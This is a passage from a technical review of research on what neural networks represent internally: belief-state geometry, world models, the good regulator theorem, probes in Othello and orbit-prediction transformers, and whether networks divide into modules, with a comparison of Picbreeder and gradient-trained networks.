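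Because some dimensions vary very little, the researchers counted how many were needed to account for 95% of the variance. The joint code would need 135 and the factored code 10. Trained transformers used about 11, even when their residual stream had 480 dimensions, more than enough for the joint code. The subspaces for the five processes were predicted to be perpendicular, and they nearly were. Recurrent networks also came closer to the factored prediction than to the joint one, but less consistently.

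This is one of the better tests in the field, because the two predictions were numerical and far apart. Both are compatible with the theory of optimal prediction, though, since either code allows perfect forecasts. The network's output step may partly explain which code the networks learned. It produces log-probabilities, and the logarithm of a product is a sum, so for independent processes the last layer can add up a contribution from each. In this experiment, each process's belief also corresponded exactly to the forecast for its own part of the next token, so the result can't show that the networks tracked anything beyond those forecasts.

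The researchers then replaced a fraction of the tokens with random ones. An observer who sees a token that one process was unlikely to produce should suspect noise, and trust the token less as evidence about the other four. Beliefs about the five processes therefore become correlated, so a factored code loses information. At every noise level, the networks settled into about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps, and at the higher levels they later expanded into more. With 20% noise, they stayed close to the factored code.

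Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers are biased towards factoring. The delay could also arise because training picks up the strongest patterns first, as it does in word embeddings, and the correlations that noise creates are weaker than the patterns in the processes themselves.

*Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extends the prediction to agents that respond to each other. Each agent is a small random machine whose behavior depends on the other's last action. The paper proves that an observer who sees every action can keep a separate belief about each agent without losing information.

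A transformer trained on the record of two such agents represented both beliefs almost perfectly, with an R² of at least 0.992. When the researchers replaced its belief about one agent with a belief from another sequence, its predictions moved about 98% of the way to those the new belief implied. This worked for some processes but not others.

They also arranged up to five agents in a ring, where each passed its output to the next. For five agents, the joint belief has 9⁵ − 1 = 59,048 dimensions and the factored belief has 40. With three or more agents, the number of dimensions that accounted for most of the networks' variance was within one of the factored prediction.

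Their most surprising prediction was that hiding information would make a network's representation larger. If the observer can't see what one agent did, its beliefs about the two agents become entangled. In their example, this raises the required number of dimensions from 8 to about 22. Networks trained on the full record needed 16 dimensions on average to account for 95% of their variance, and those trained with one agent's actions hidden needed 27. The increase appeared in all ten comparisons, but the networks trained on the full record used twice the predicted maximum of 8 dimensions.

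### Beliefs that a network no longer needs

A theory of what information a predictor needs doesn't establish that the predictor will discard the rest. In an informal experiment in 2026, a toy transformer kept a record of a hidden coin flip long after the flip had stopped affecting the tokens. Erasing the record at that point didn't change the model's predictions, but erasing it earlier made them much worse.

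The network still kept a record of a single flip when its residual stream was narrowed, probably because attention could recover the flip from earlier tokens. When there were many outdated flips to store, narrower networks lost the oldest ones first. The theory's list of belief states is therefore a poor guide to what a network won't represent, which someone checking it for safety would often want to know.

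### Language models reading artificial data

All these networks were small and trained on data from generators that the researchers had written. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), Balcells, Lee and colleagues gave six ordinary language models long strings of letters, such as F Q V F Q, generated by 40 HMMs. They had designed 30 of the HMMs themselves, so the models were unlikely to have seen those before. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off.

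After that point, linear regression could read the HMM's belief states from the activations. In the best layer for each combination of model and HMM, R² on held-out positions ranged from 0.83 to 0.99. For two of the four families of HMMs, the activations contained more information about the belief than the true next-token probabilities do. Replacing one belief with another moved the models' predictions towards those the new belief implied, but inserting a random belief did not.

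The R² values need careful interpretation because a regression on thousands of activations can evidently build much of a belief from a record of recent letters. In one control, Balcells and colleagues gave the models strings in which each letter depended on at most the one before, then used the regression to predict the beliefs that the full HMM would assign to the last few letters. It still did surprisingly well in three of the four families. The extra accuracy on the real strings was smaller, although it varied across HMMs roughly as the theory predicted. Beliefs also include the next-token probabilities, and the researchers could not establish that the rest of the belief affects later predictions.

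In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) defend a rival account in which models predict from a window of recent tokens and never update a running belief. They trained a one-layer transformer on a single HMM and found that its output weights almost equalled those of the best linear predictor using the last eight tokens. In the language model Qwen-3-1.7B, they could read the correct belief from the first few layers for one kind of HMM, but patching those layers did not change the output. Patching the belief in later layers did change it. Patching the window predictor's representation had a stronger effect than patching those of the other approximate methods they tried.

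The last comparison somewhat favors the window account, because the researchers patched the window predictor's score for each possible next token, which is already very close to the model's output. The two accounts also overlap, since the last few tokens usually determine most of the belief. Balcells and colleagues found that the predictions of their main model, Qwen3.5-9B, were typically about as accurate as those of an observer who remembers only the last three to five letters. A regression used to find beliefs will succeed under either account. To tell the accounts apart, researchers would need processes in which a token from long ago still matters and can't be inferred from recent ones.

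### Ordinary text

Nobody knows the generator of natural language, so we can't compute the correct beliefs and use a regression to look for them in a network. Even if we could, the joint belief would have far more dimensions than any residual stream. Shai and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that this is already true of board games, where each position acts as a belief state. A network has to compress such a belief, and the original theory doesn't predict how. The directions for individual squares in Othello-GPT look like a factored code, but researchers found them without this theory.

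In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched for belief states in Gemma-2-9B without knowing what they should be. Levinson grouped related features from a sparse autoencoder and looked for groups whose combined activations filled a triangle or a tetrahedron, as beliefs about three or four hidden states would. On a toy transformer with five known processes, the method recovered all five, with an average R² of 0.61. On Gemma, it produced 13 candidates.

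If a group encodes a belief, a point's position in the shape should predict the next token better than any single feature in the group. Five of the 13 candidates passed this test on at least some of the data, and none of the three groups made from random features did. The test is lenient, because a position consists of several numbers and may predict better than a single feature even if it isn't a set of probabilities.

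Levinson also tried to steer the model towards particular corners. Only one candidate both passed the first test and could be steered. It scored 0.42, compared with 0.36 for the best random group. Its corners seemed to stand for text in the third, first and second person, but a language model asked to recognise typical text for the second-person corner usually failed. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary and says that confirming it would require text whose hidden states are known.

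## The argument that accurate prediction requires a world model

Nobody can compute the correct belief states for ordinary text, but many people still argue that a network trained on it must represent the world the text describes. They usually call this a world model, meaning an internal representation of the state and rules of whatever the data describe. Usage varies, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists video generators, learned simulators and models of an environment's dynamics among the things researchers call world models. A network might also represent the state without the rules, for example by recording every disc on an Othello board without having any general rule for flipping them.

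### What text can teach

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, made the best-known case for world models in a March 2023 interview, transcribed in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). He argued that to compress the statistics of text very well, a network has to learn "some representation of the process that produced the text", which includes the people who wrote it. In *Ilya Sutskever*, Dwarkesh Patel suggested that next-token prediction might never surpass human performance. Sutskever disagreed, arguing that a network could deduce people's thoughts and feelings from what they write.

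Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained networks on records of an agent moving at random along a short line of positions. Each token is a step left, a step right or a pause, and the agent can't step off either end. With five positions, a predictor that uses only the frequency of each token can't get its average error below 1.58 bits per token. A predictor that tracks the agent's position can reach 1.40, because it can rule out impossible steps. Training therefore rewards tracking the position, but the improvement is small, and a predictor that uses only the last few steps can achieve part of it. Checking only whether predicted moves are legal wouldn't reveal the difference, since a predictor that always guessed "pause" would never make an illegal move.

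In his argument, Sutskever doesn't specify how low the error must be before a network has to represent the process, or which parts of the process it will represent.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller had argued the opposite in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They imagine two people on separate islands who exchange messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable and learns to predict one person's replies without seeing the islands. It then cuts the cable and answers in that person's place. The octopus can manage small talk, but it can't help when the other person asks how to make a weapon out of sticks to fend off an attacking bear. Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between the form of language and what a speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. They conclude that a system trained only on form has no way to learn meaning.

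They also gave GPT-2 a message about a bear and got useless replies. Current language models give sensible advice, presumably in part because the web contains a lot of text about bears. This counts against the practical forecast the story suggests, but the argument itself is about the link between words and things, which a network could lack even if it encoded how things relate to one another. For example, probes can read latitude and longitude from language models, which shows that the activations contain something like a map, but the researchers supplied the connection to real places when they labelled the probes' training examples.

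Sutskever's claim is mainly about structure and Bender and Koller's is about reference, so the two sides disagree less about what networks represent internally than they appear to. Neither side named a feature, a layer or an experiment that could have proved it wrong.

### The good regulator theorem

Theorems offer more precise claims. The oldest one comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, consider a system in a random state S and a regulator that responds with an action R. Together, S and R determine an outcome Z. A regulator is successful if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which means minimising the entropy

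H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

The entropy of the outcome is zero if the outcome is always the same. According to the theorem, the simplest regulator that makes this entropy as low as possible chooses its action as a function of the system's state.

The proof is short. Suppose the regulator tosses a coin in some state to choose between two actions that lead to different outcomes. It could lower the entropy by always choosing the action that leads to the more common outcome, so it wasn't optimal. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) gives an example with three equally likely states, in which tossing a coin in one of them produces one outcome 5/6 of the time and another 1/6 of the time. The entropy is 0.65 bits with the coin toss and zero without it. If both actions lead to the same outcome, the coin toss doesn't raise the entropy, but Conant and Ashby exclude it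 as unnecessarily complex. They acknowledge that some optimal regulators are therefore not models, despite their paper's title.

A bigger problem is that the definition of "model" is very weak. The regulator's action has to be a function of the system's state, but the function may be constant. If a building stays at 20 °C in any weather with the heating off, a thermostat that never does anything is an optimal regulator, and by this definition it is a model of the weather. A thermostat that reliably heats the room to 350 °F also counts as good, because the resulting temperature is perfectly predictable. The proof also assumes that the regulator observes the system's state directly, so it never has to infer or remember anything.

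*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) adds conditions under which a regulator must store something more like a model. The regulator sees some data now but acts later, after learning which of many problems it faces. It must act optimally and store as little information as possible in the meantime. Suppose it reads a barometer in the morning and later has to accept or refuse a bet on rain. If the odds are certain to be even, it only needs to remember whether rain is more likely than not. If the odds could be anything, it has to remember the probability of rain, because beliefs of 0.6 and 0.7 call for different decisions when a bet that pays $1 costs 65 cents. In general, it has to store its whole belief state. However, standard training doesn't minimise stored information, and a transformer doesn't have to store a summary of the past.

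Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, keep the claim that every good regulator has a model, but weaken the meaning of "model" in a different way. They prove that whenever an agent keeps itself and its environment within some set of good states, an observer can interpret its internal states as beliefs about the environment that update with its sensory input. The observer chooses the interpretation, and the beliefs may be trivial. The theorem therefore covers simple robots that perform tasks with no apparent model, but it cannot be used to predict anything specific about what is inside them.

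### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that reliably achieves many different goals must have an internal model of the world. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had proposed in 1991 that an intelligent agent could do without one, because the world is its own best model.

Their environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P, and the agent can always get from any state to any other. A goal is a series of up to n subgoals, or a choice between several such series. The agent doesn't have to be perfect, but for every goal it must satisfy a regret condition:

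chance that the agent succeeds ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance

The theorem states that anyone who can query such an agent can compute an estimate P̂ of each probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a perfect agent and P = 0.5, the bound is 0.10 when n = 51 and 0.05 when n = 201.

The estimate comes from offering the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose a robot's push opens a stiff door 70% of the time, and the door swings shut after each push. We tell the robot either to press a red button and then have at most k of its next 100 pushes succeed, or to press a blue button and then have more than k succeed. The button it presses shows which result is more likely. An ideal robot presses blue for every k up to 69 and red from 70 onwards, because 70 is the median number of successes. Dividing this switching point by 100 gives the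 estimate, 0.7. If δ = 0.2, the robot may press the wrong button only when the worse option is at least 80% as likely as the better one. This is true only for k = 69 and k = 70, so its switching point is off by at most one.

The result doesn't extend to agents that care only about the next state. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of such an agent may reveal nothing about the probabilities, even if the agent is optimal. The original proof assumed that the agent never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes that assumption for δ below ½, though the resulting estimate is less accurate. It also extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment.

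One objection is that the premise already contains most of the conclusion. The goals in the proof are close to questions about the environment's probabilities, so an agent that does well on all of them must have learned those probabilities. Real agents also tend to violate the regret condition. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and every agent failed completely at some goals, which makes δ = 1 and leaves the bound with no guarantee. Even so, a simplified version of their procedure recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. The method therefore works better than the theorem guarantees, at least in a small environment.

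The proof treats the agent as a black box, which is a more serious limit for anyone predicting internals. Richens and colleagues state that they prove a world model exists in the agent's behaviour, but not that the agent uses it, for example to plan. A table that listed the best action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem, although no entry would contain the number 0.7. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a probe to find the probabilities in a network's activations. It also covers only one transition at a time, so an agent that faces a thousand identical doors could satisfy it with a separate fact about each door and no general rule.

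The theorem can also be too weak to show that an agent has learned about rare events. If P = 0.01 and n = 101, the error bound is 0.014 even for a perfect agent. This is larger than P, so the agent might not know that the transition is possible.

The theorem doesn't help Sutskever's argument much, because a network trained only to predict text isn't pursuing goals. If the environment's whole state is visible, a network that accurately predicts the next state after each action is already a world model by Richens and colleagues' definition. The interesting question is what a network learns about things its data don't show directly.

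### Valid turns on an impossible map

Probes and interventions can show that a network encodes and uses the state, as they did for the board in Othello-GPT. But they don't show that the network has the rules in a form compact enough to carry over to new situations.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York City, without giving them a street map, and tested whether they had learned a coherent one. By the usual standards they had, because they almost always proposed legal turns and a probe could usually read the taxi's current intersection from their activations.

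The researchers then compared different routes to the same intersection. If two such routes also have the same destination, they can continue in exactly the same ways, so a network with a coherent map should accept the same continuations after both, but the networks often didn't. When the researchers reconstructed the map implied by the networks' directions, it contained streets that don't exist, some of which ran over other streets at impossible angles. These errors mattered when the researchers forced detours. Networks trained on efficient routes often failed to reach the destination, while networks trained on random walks through the city did much better, probably because they had seen many more of the situations that a detour creates.

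Decoding the intersection didn't show whether the network treated it as the same place regardless of the taxi's route. More varied data produced a better map, which supports part of Sutskever's argument.

### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested how a trained network generalises when it learns something new from a few examples. They call the test an inductive bias probe, although it doesn't read activations as an ordinary probe does. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to generalise in one way rather than another when the data permit both.

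For Othello, they assigned a random label, 0 or 1, to each board position. They fine-tuned a trained network on a small sample of labelled games, recorded its predictions for other games, and repeated the process with new random labels. If the network generalises from the board, two games that reach the same board by different moves should receive the same prediction each time, and games with different boards should often receive different predictions. The table scores two kinds of network on both measures, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Mamba is an alternative to the transformer that keeps a running summary of the text so far.

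| Network | Same board, same prediction | Different boards, different predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, not trained on Othello | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained on Othello | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Mamba, not trained on Othello | 0.30 | 0.93 |
| Mamba, trained on Othello | 0.68 | 0.73 |

Learning to predict Othello moves gave the transformer no advantage on either score, even though its top prediction was legal at least about 90% of the time. Networks that scored better also did better when fine-tuned on real questions about the board, such as whether black has more discs than white.

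A network can score low even if its activations encode the board. If they also encode the order of the moves, a few labelled games can't show which of the two matters, and fine-tuning may pick up the order. The test measures whether the network tends to generalise from the board rather than from other information it encodes, which is a stronger requirement than encoding the board or using it to choose moves.

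### Many local rules

The networks seem to have been biased toward something closer to their training task. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks to output the whole board, the output boards often contained errors but still implied exactly the right set of legal moves. In the inductive bias probe, too, networks were more likely to confuse two boards if the same moves were legal on both. An optimal predictor would distinguish such boards, because they can lead to different legal moves later in the game.

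Vafa and colleagues relate this to two studies from 2024, one of a network trained on Othello and one of arithmetic in language models. Both concluded that the networks relied on a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of rules that each cover a few cases. In Othello, one such rule might be that if a player has just taken C4 and already holds E4, and the opponent holds D4, then D4 changes hands. A network might learn hundreds of these rules where a programmer would write a single rule that covers every line on the board.

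A network could use hundreds of narrow rules to keep an accurate record of the board, so heuristics are compatible with a world model, although the two are often presented as alternatives. Such a network would represent the state of the board without using compact, general rules to track it. Training does little to favor general rules as long as the narrow ones cover the training games. The narrow rules would fail mainly on positions unlike those in training.

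### Planets without gravity

The clearest test of compact rules used planetary motion, which follows a one-line law. Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems with Newton's laws and recorded the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals. They then trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict the next positions. Its predictions on new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999.

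They then fine-tuned the network on 100 small datasets whose outputs were simple functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, the quantities that determine the motion in Newton's theory. The network generalised poorly, often giving similar outputs for orbits in very different states and different outputs for orbits in similar states.

Next they fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which should equal

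F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The predictions were poor. To find out what law they implied, the researchers used symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. They applied it to five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). A simpler model that received the true masses, positions and velocities as inputs led to the correct law every time.

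Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. The poor force predictions are good evidence that it didn't generalise from Newton's law, but the five formulas add less evidence than they seem to. If predictions are wrong in an irregular way, a search for formulas will fit each sample's irregularities and return a different formula each time, whether or not the network contains anything like five laws.

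The test also requires predicting the force on a planet, which can barely be inferred from its orbit. Dividing the force by the planet's mass gives its acceleration, and the mass cancels out, so a light planet and a heavy one follow almost the same path. A network given only positions therefore can't work out the force on a planet it wasn't trained on, even if it has learned the law of gravity. The model that recovered Newton's law was given the masses. The missing masses don't explain everything that went wrong, since the network's implied laws also had the wrong dependence on distance, but a test based on acceleration would have been fairer.

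### Newton with a shorter memory

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the data was fed to the network. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. The tokens' vectors start out random, so those of neighbouring bins are initially no more alike than those of any other two bins. Liu and colleagues found that, in the trained network, the best linear probe recovered a bin's position from its vector with an R² of only 0.86. A circular orbit came out as a blurred cloud, which makes it hard to calculate distances accurately.

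Replacing the bins with ordinary numbers made small errors accumulate when the network predicted many steps ahead. Adding noise to the input positions during training fixed this. Networks trained this way on simplified orbits, with a single planet and a fixed sun, predicted well but didn't represent the force precisely until their input was limited to the last two positions.

Newton's laws explain why two positions are enough. For a short time step Δt, with the sun at the origin and M as its mass, the next position is approximately

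x(t + Δt) ≈ 2x(t) − x(t − Δt) − GM Δt² x(t) / r³

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last is the pull of gravity. In a circular orbit of radius 1, with the experiment's values of GM = 1 and Δt = 0.2, a planet at (0.980, −0.199) moves to (1, 0) in one time step. A straight line would then take it to (1.020, 0.199), but gravity pulls the first coordinate back by 0.04, to the correct value of 0.980. A network given only two positions has to calculate something very close to the force, but one given 100 can instead fit an ellipse to them and follow the curve, as Johannes Kepler did before Newton.

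Linear probes showed this difference. They recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999 from the network that saw two positions and about 0.9 from the one that saw 100. They recovered the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.9 from the first network and about 0.998 from the second.

The networks with the longer memory also made smaller errors, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. This is a problem for the argument that accurate prediction leads a network to represent the underlying process, since the more accurate networks represented the force less precisely. However, they still represented the planet's state in another form, because its position, ellipse and direction of travel together determine its velocity. Probes for force alone would have understated what these networks represented.

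Liu and colleagues speculate that only the force-based network would handle situations unlike its training data, but they did not test this. They also didn't rerun the inductive bias probe or alter the force encoded in the activations to see whether the predictions would change to match. The formula above gives good reason to expect the network to encode the force, and their probes show that it does, but the probes don't show that it could apply Newton's law to a system with two suns.

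## The prediction that networks divide into modules

A programmer simulating a planet with two suns would write one function for gravity and use it for both. A module in a neural network is similarly a group of neurons that does one job and affects the rest of the network mainly through its result. If networks divide into modules, researchers can study them one part at a time, and a skill learned in one setting is more likely to carry over to others. Much of the argument for expecting modules comes from biology, where the same question arises about brains and metabolism.

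### What could make a network modular

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) write in *The evolutionary origins of modularity* that the leading biological explanation for modularity is an environment that keeps changing but presents the same sub-problems in new combinations. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, call such changes modularly varying goals, an idea from Kashtan and Alon (2005). Suppose a network receives eight pixels and has to report whether there are objects on both the left and the right. Later the goal changes to reporting whether there is an object on either side. A network with a separate detector for each side only needs to change how it combines their outputs. In simulations, networks became modular when they evolved under such switching goals, but not when they evolved under a fixed goal.

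Ordinary gradient descent lacks this switching because it reduces a single average error over a fixed body of data. A language model's training data includes addition in both recipes and company accounts, but the two are mixed together throughout training, so being easy to rewire is no advantage.

Clune and colleagues tested a different cause, the cost of connections. Nerve fibres take material and energy, and a network with few long connections may end up in clusters as a by-product. They measured clustering with a standard score:

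Q = Σ [(links inside the module / all links) − (module's share of all link ends)²]

The sum runs over modules, and the second term is the fraction of links expected to fall within a module by chance. If two modules have four internal links each and one link joins them, each module contains 4/9 of the links and half of the link ends, so Q = 2 × (4/9 − 1/4), or about 0.39.

The networks evolved on the eight-pixel task for 25,000 generations. Their modularity score (Q) was 0.18 under selection for performance alone and 0.42 when selection also favored short connections. The left and right inputs fell into different modules in 56% of trials with selection for short connections, and in none without it. When the goal changed from "both sides" to "either side", the networks evolved with selection for short connections typically adapted in 3 generations, and the others in 65.

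Clune and colleagues also found perfect solutions at both high and low levels of modularity. Good performance is therefore no reason to expect modules, and if networks become modular, something other than performance has to favor it.

Standard gradient descent has no connection cost. The network's neurons have no positions, and a link between any two adds no penalty. The nearest equivalent is weight decay, but it penalizes squared weights, so it can favor more connections. A single link of strength 1 has a penalty of 1, while two links of strength ½ that carry the same signal have a total penalty of ½.

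The way weights change may also affect whether modules form. *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* (Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues, 2013) found that mutations which add random numbers to connections produce modules only in special situations. Gradient descent also adds to weights, but its steps aren't random, so the result is at most a hint that gradient descent behaves the same way.

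The argument from reuse applies more directly to artificial networks. If many tasks involve the same calculation, a network with limited capacity should learn it once. The argument relies on that limit, which real networks do have. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) found that parts of small networks specialised only when the features of the environment were meaningfully separable, and mostly when resources were very scarce.

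However, the design of a transformer restricts reuse. It applies the same weights to every token but runs each layer only once per token. To work out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing out intermediate steps, a model has to add, multiply and then add again. An adding circuit in one layer can't perform the second addition, because by then the computation has moved on to later layers. The model needs another copy of the circuit in a later layer, even though sharing one would save room.

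### Clusters in the weights

The simplest test treats a trained network as a graph, with neurons as points and weights as links, and looks for clusters. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) describes dividing the neurons into four groups and computing the n-cut:

n-cut = Σ (weight of links leaving the group / weight of all link ends in the group)

A low n-cut means the groups are well separated. In the nine-link example, one link leaves each module and each module has nine link ends, so the n-cut is 1/9 + 1/9, or about 0.22.

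A few large weights can produce clusters by accident, so the researchers also randomly shuffled each network's weights 320 times. After pruning, which deletes many connections, the networks often had clearer clusters than any of their 320 shuffled versions. But they were "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". Pruning also acts as a crude penalty on connections, which ordinary training lacks.

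*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) extends the test to large image classifiers trained by other groups. Trained networks were typically more clustered than untrained ones, and often more clustered than the same networks with their weights shuffled. Training therefore tends to produce some clustering, but far too little to divide a network into separate parts.

### Clusters without functions, and functions without clusters

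A network's connections can form clusters without each cluster performing a separate function. Clune and colleagues gave some of their networks a task with no separable parts, reporting whether any four of the eight pixels were on, and the connection cost still raised the modularity score Q. Béna and Goodman likewise found that building a network out of separate modules does not in general make the modules specialise.

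A network can also have separable functions that don't appear in a graph of its neurons. The two neurons in the earlier example both respond to language and formality, but either feature can still be changed without affecting the other. The factored belief states in small transformers were separate in this sense, since each process had its own subspace.

The argument from reuse predicts modules that are especially hard to find with graph clustering. If ten circuits use the same adding module, it has links to all ten and no longer looks isolated. *Neural Sculpting* (2023) reports that modularity scores often fail to distinguish networks with reused sub-functions from other structures, including a single densely connected function.

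A weight mask tests for separable functions more directly. Researchers freeze a trained network and search for a subset of weights that can still perform one sub-task with all other weights switched off. If deleting that subset stops the network from performing the sub-task but leaves its other abilities intact, the network has a functional module, whatever its graph looks like. The search is a kind of training, so it may assemble a circuit that the network never used. Running the same search on an untrained network helps to rule this out.

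Vision research offers evidence about when separate modules would help a network. *A tale of two lexica* summarises work by Dobs and colleagues, who trained two networks with the same architecture, one to classify faces and the other to classify objects. Each network did worse on the other's task than the network trained for it. The best features for faces are evidently not the best for objects, so a network that has to do both tasks could benefit from keeping them separate. An engineer could check for this before training the combined network by measuring how well each task's features serve the other.

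### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) presents the strongest challenge to the prediction that networks divide into modules. It compares networks that produce the same image. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so running it on every position produces the full image. Plotting a neuron's activation at every position also produces an image, and doing this for every neuron makes the whole internal computation visible.

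One set of networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures, each drawn by a network. A visitor saw 15 images and chose one or more as parents, and the site produced a new set from randomly altered copies of the parents' networks. Over many generations, the networks gained neurons and connections. One lineage produced a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted the skull's network to a standard layered form, gave a copy new random weights, and trained the copy by gradient descent to draw the same skull. The two pictures were effectively identical.

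The two networks' neurons differed. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and separate neurons corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network's neurons showed irregular patterns, with no symmetry until the output. When the researchers varied single weights, some changes in the Picbreeder network made the skull open its mouth or wink, while changes in the trained network distorted the picture in meaningless ways.

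Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured, because the network handles the two sides of the skull separately, and entangled, because changing one feature disturbs unrelated ones. They call the ideal a unified factored representation.

Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, use a simpler case, the function y = |x|. It can be written in two ways that give the same outputs when k, a and b all equal 1:

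unified: y = k × [ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)]

fractured: y = a × ReLU(x) + b × ReLU(−x)

Raising k to 2 doubles the slope on both sides, while raising a to 2 doubles it only on the right and breaks the symmetry. No test of the original outputs could distinguish the two networks, but they differ in which functions they can easily be changed to compute.

Kumar and colleagues also checked whether the trained network in the skull comparison has tidy features along directions that don't line up with its neurons. They examined its principal components, the directions in which activations vary most, and changed its weights in random directions. They still found disorder, so a simple rotation of tidy features is an unlikely explanation, though the network could still have a tidy code of a more complicated kind.

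"Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning" suggests that the order of learning matters. The ancestors of the skull image evolved on Picbreeder were symmetric long before they looked like skulls, so later features were built on symmetry. But a language model is trained on calculus and arithmetic at the same time. It may develop separate arithmetic for calculus because its general arithmetic isn't yet good enough to reuse.

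Kumar and colleagues' evidence from language models is much weaker. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in three out of three trials, but failed every time with 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. Kumar and colleagues reply that a model with better coverage may still be fractured inside. That is possible, but it means that no improvement in behaviour could count as evidence against their view. The narrow rules found in Othello networks are better evidence because they concern the networks' internals.

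### Is gradient descent to blame?

The comparison shows that identical behaviour can come from very different internals. It is weaker evidence about gradient descent, because the two networks were selected for different things. Picbreeder's visitors chose parents partly by how interesting their altered copies looked, so they favoured networks in which small changes have sensible effects, which is the property that varying the weights tests. The trained network only had to match the pixels of one picture, and the task did not reward it for being able to draw others.

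Evolution toward a fixed target does not do much better. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier experiments that used Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm to reproduce particular images without human guidance. The resulting networks were far more bloated than the originals. Kumar's group therefore attributes the problem more to the fixed objective than to gradient descent itself.

*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes a rerun of Picbreeder with AI models choosing the images. Changing the weights of one resulting network that drew a skull altered the picture fairly smoothly, without the chaos seen in the gradient-trained network, but the evolved network had no separate controls for the mouth or eyes. The paper notes that the skulls differed, and that evolution, unlike gradient descent, could change the wiring.

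*Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (Do, Shah and colleagues, 2026) showed that a network's wiring affects the features it learns. When the team kept the Picbreeder network's sparse connections, replaced its other weights with random ones, and trained it by gradient descent, many of its neurons became symmetric. They also started with a dense network and repeatedly removed neurons that duplicated others, which cut it from 5,477 weights to 343 and made its features clearer and more symmetric. Three standard pruning methods that kept the same number of weights did not produce this improvement. The benefit also peaked at a particular depth for each picture and fell quickly in shallower or deeper networks.

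Their score is the fraction of weights that can be changed while a vision-language model still recognises the object. This is imperfect evidence of modules, because a network with so many redundant connections that no single weight mattered would get a perfect score without having any. The pictures of the neurons are better evidence.

Another reply is to change the training objective. *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include two of Kumar's co-authors, trained a second network to compress the main network's activations and rewarded the main network for being easy to compress. On a Picbreeder butterfly, this produced visibly more regular features. The paper then trained transformers on division modulo 97, a task on which networks often memorise the training examples long before they learn the general rule. This delayed learning is called grokking. With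 weight decay, the extra objective reduced the typical number of training steps before grokking by a factor of about 12.

In their comparison run, a transformer with weight decay alone fitted its training examples in under 1,000 steps and generalised after about 79,000, by which time it had highly regular internal patterns. Gradient descent can therefore reach an orderly solution without special help when one rule governs thousands of examples. A single skull provides only one example of symmetry. Kumar and colleagues suggest training on many skulls, which might lead the network to unify the two sides.

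Lehman and Stanley tested whether such order is useful by repeatedly training networks on one part of a pattern, first towards a variation and then back to the original, and checking whether the untouched part survived. Networks with unified representations preserved it substantially better. The benefit depended on the variation suiting the representation, and a large enough change could break it.

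They also point out that the same data can fit several unified representations. For example, between −1 and 1, |x| looks the same as one section of a repeating triangle wave. Someone who correctly predicted that a network would find a unified representation would still not know which one.

### A shared workspace

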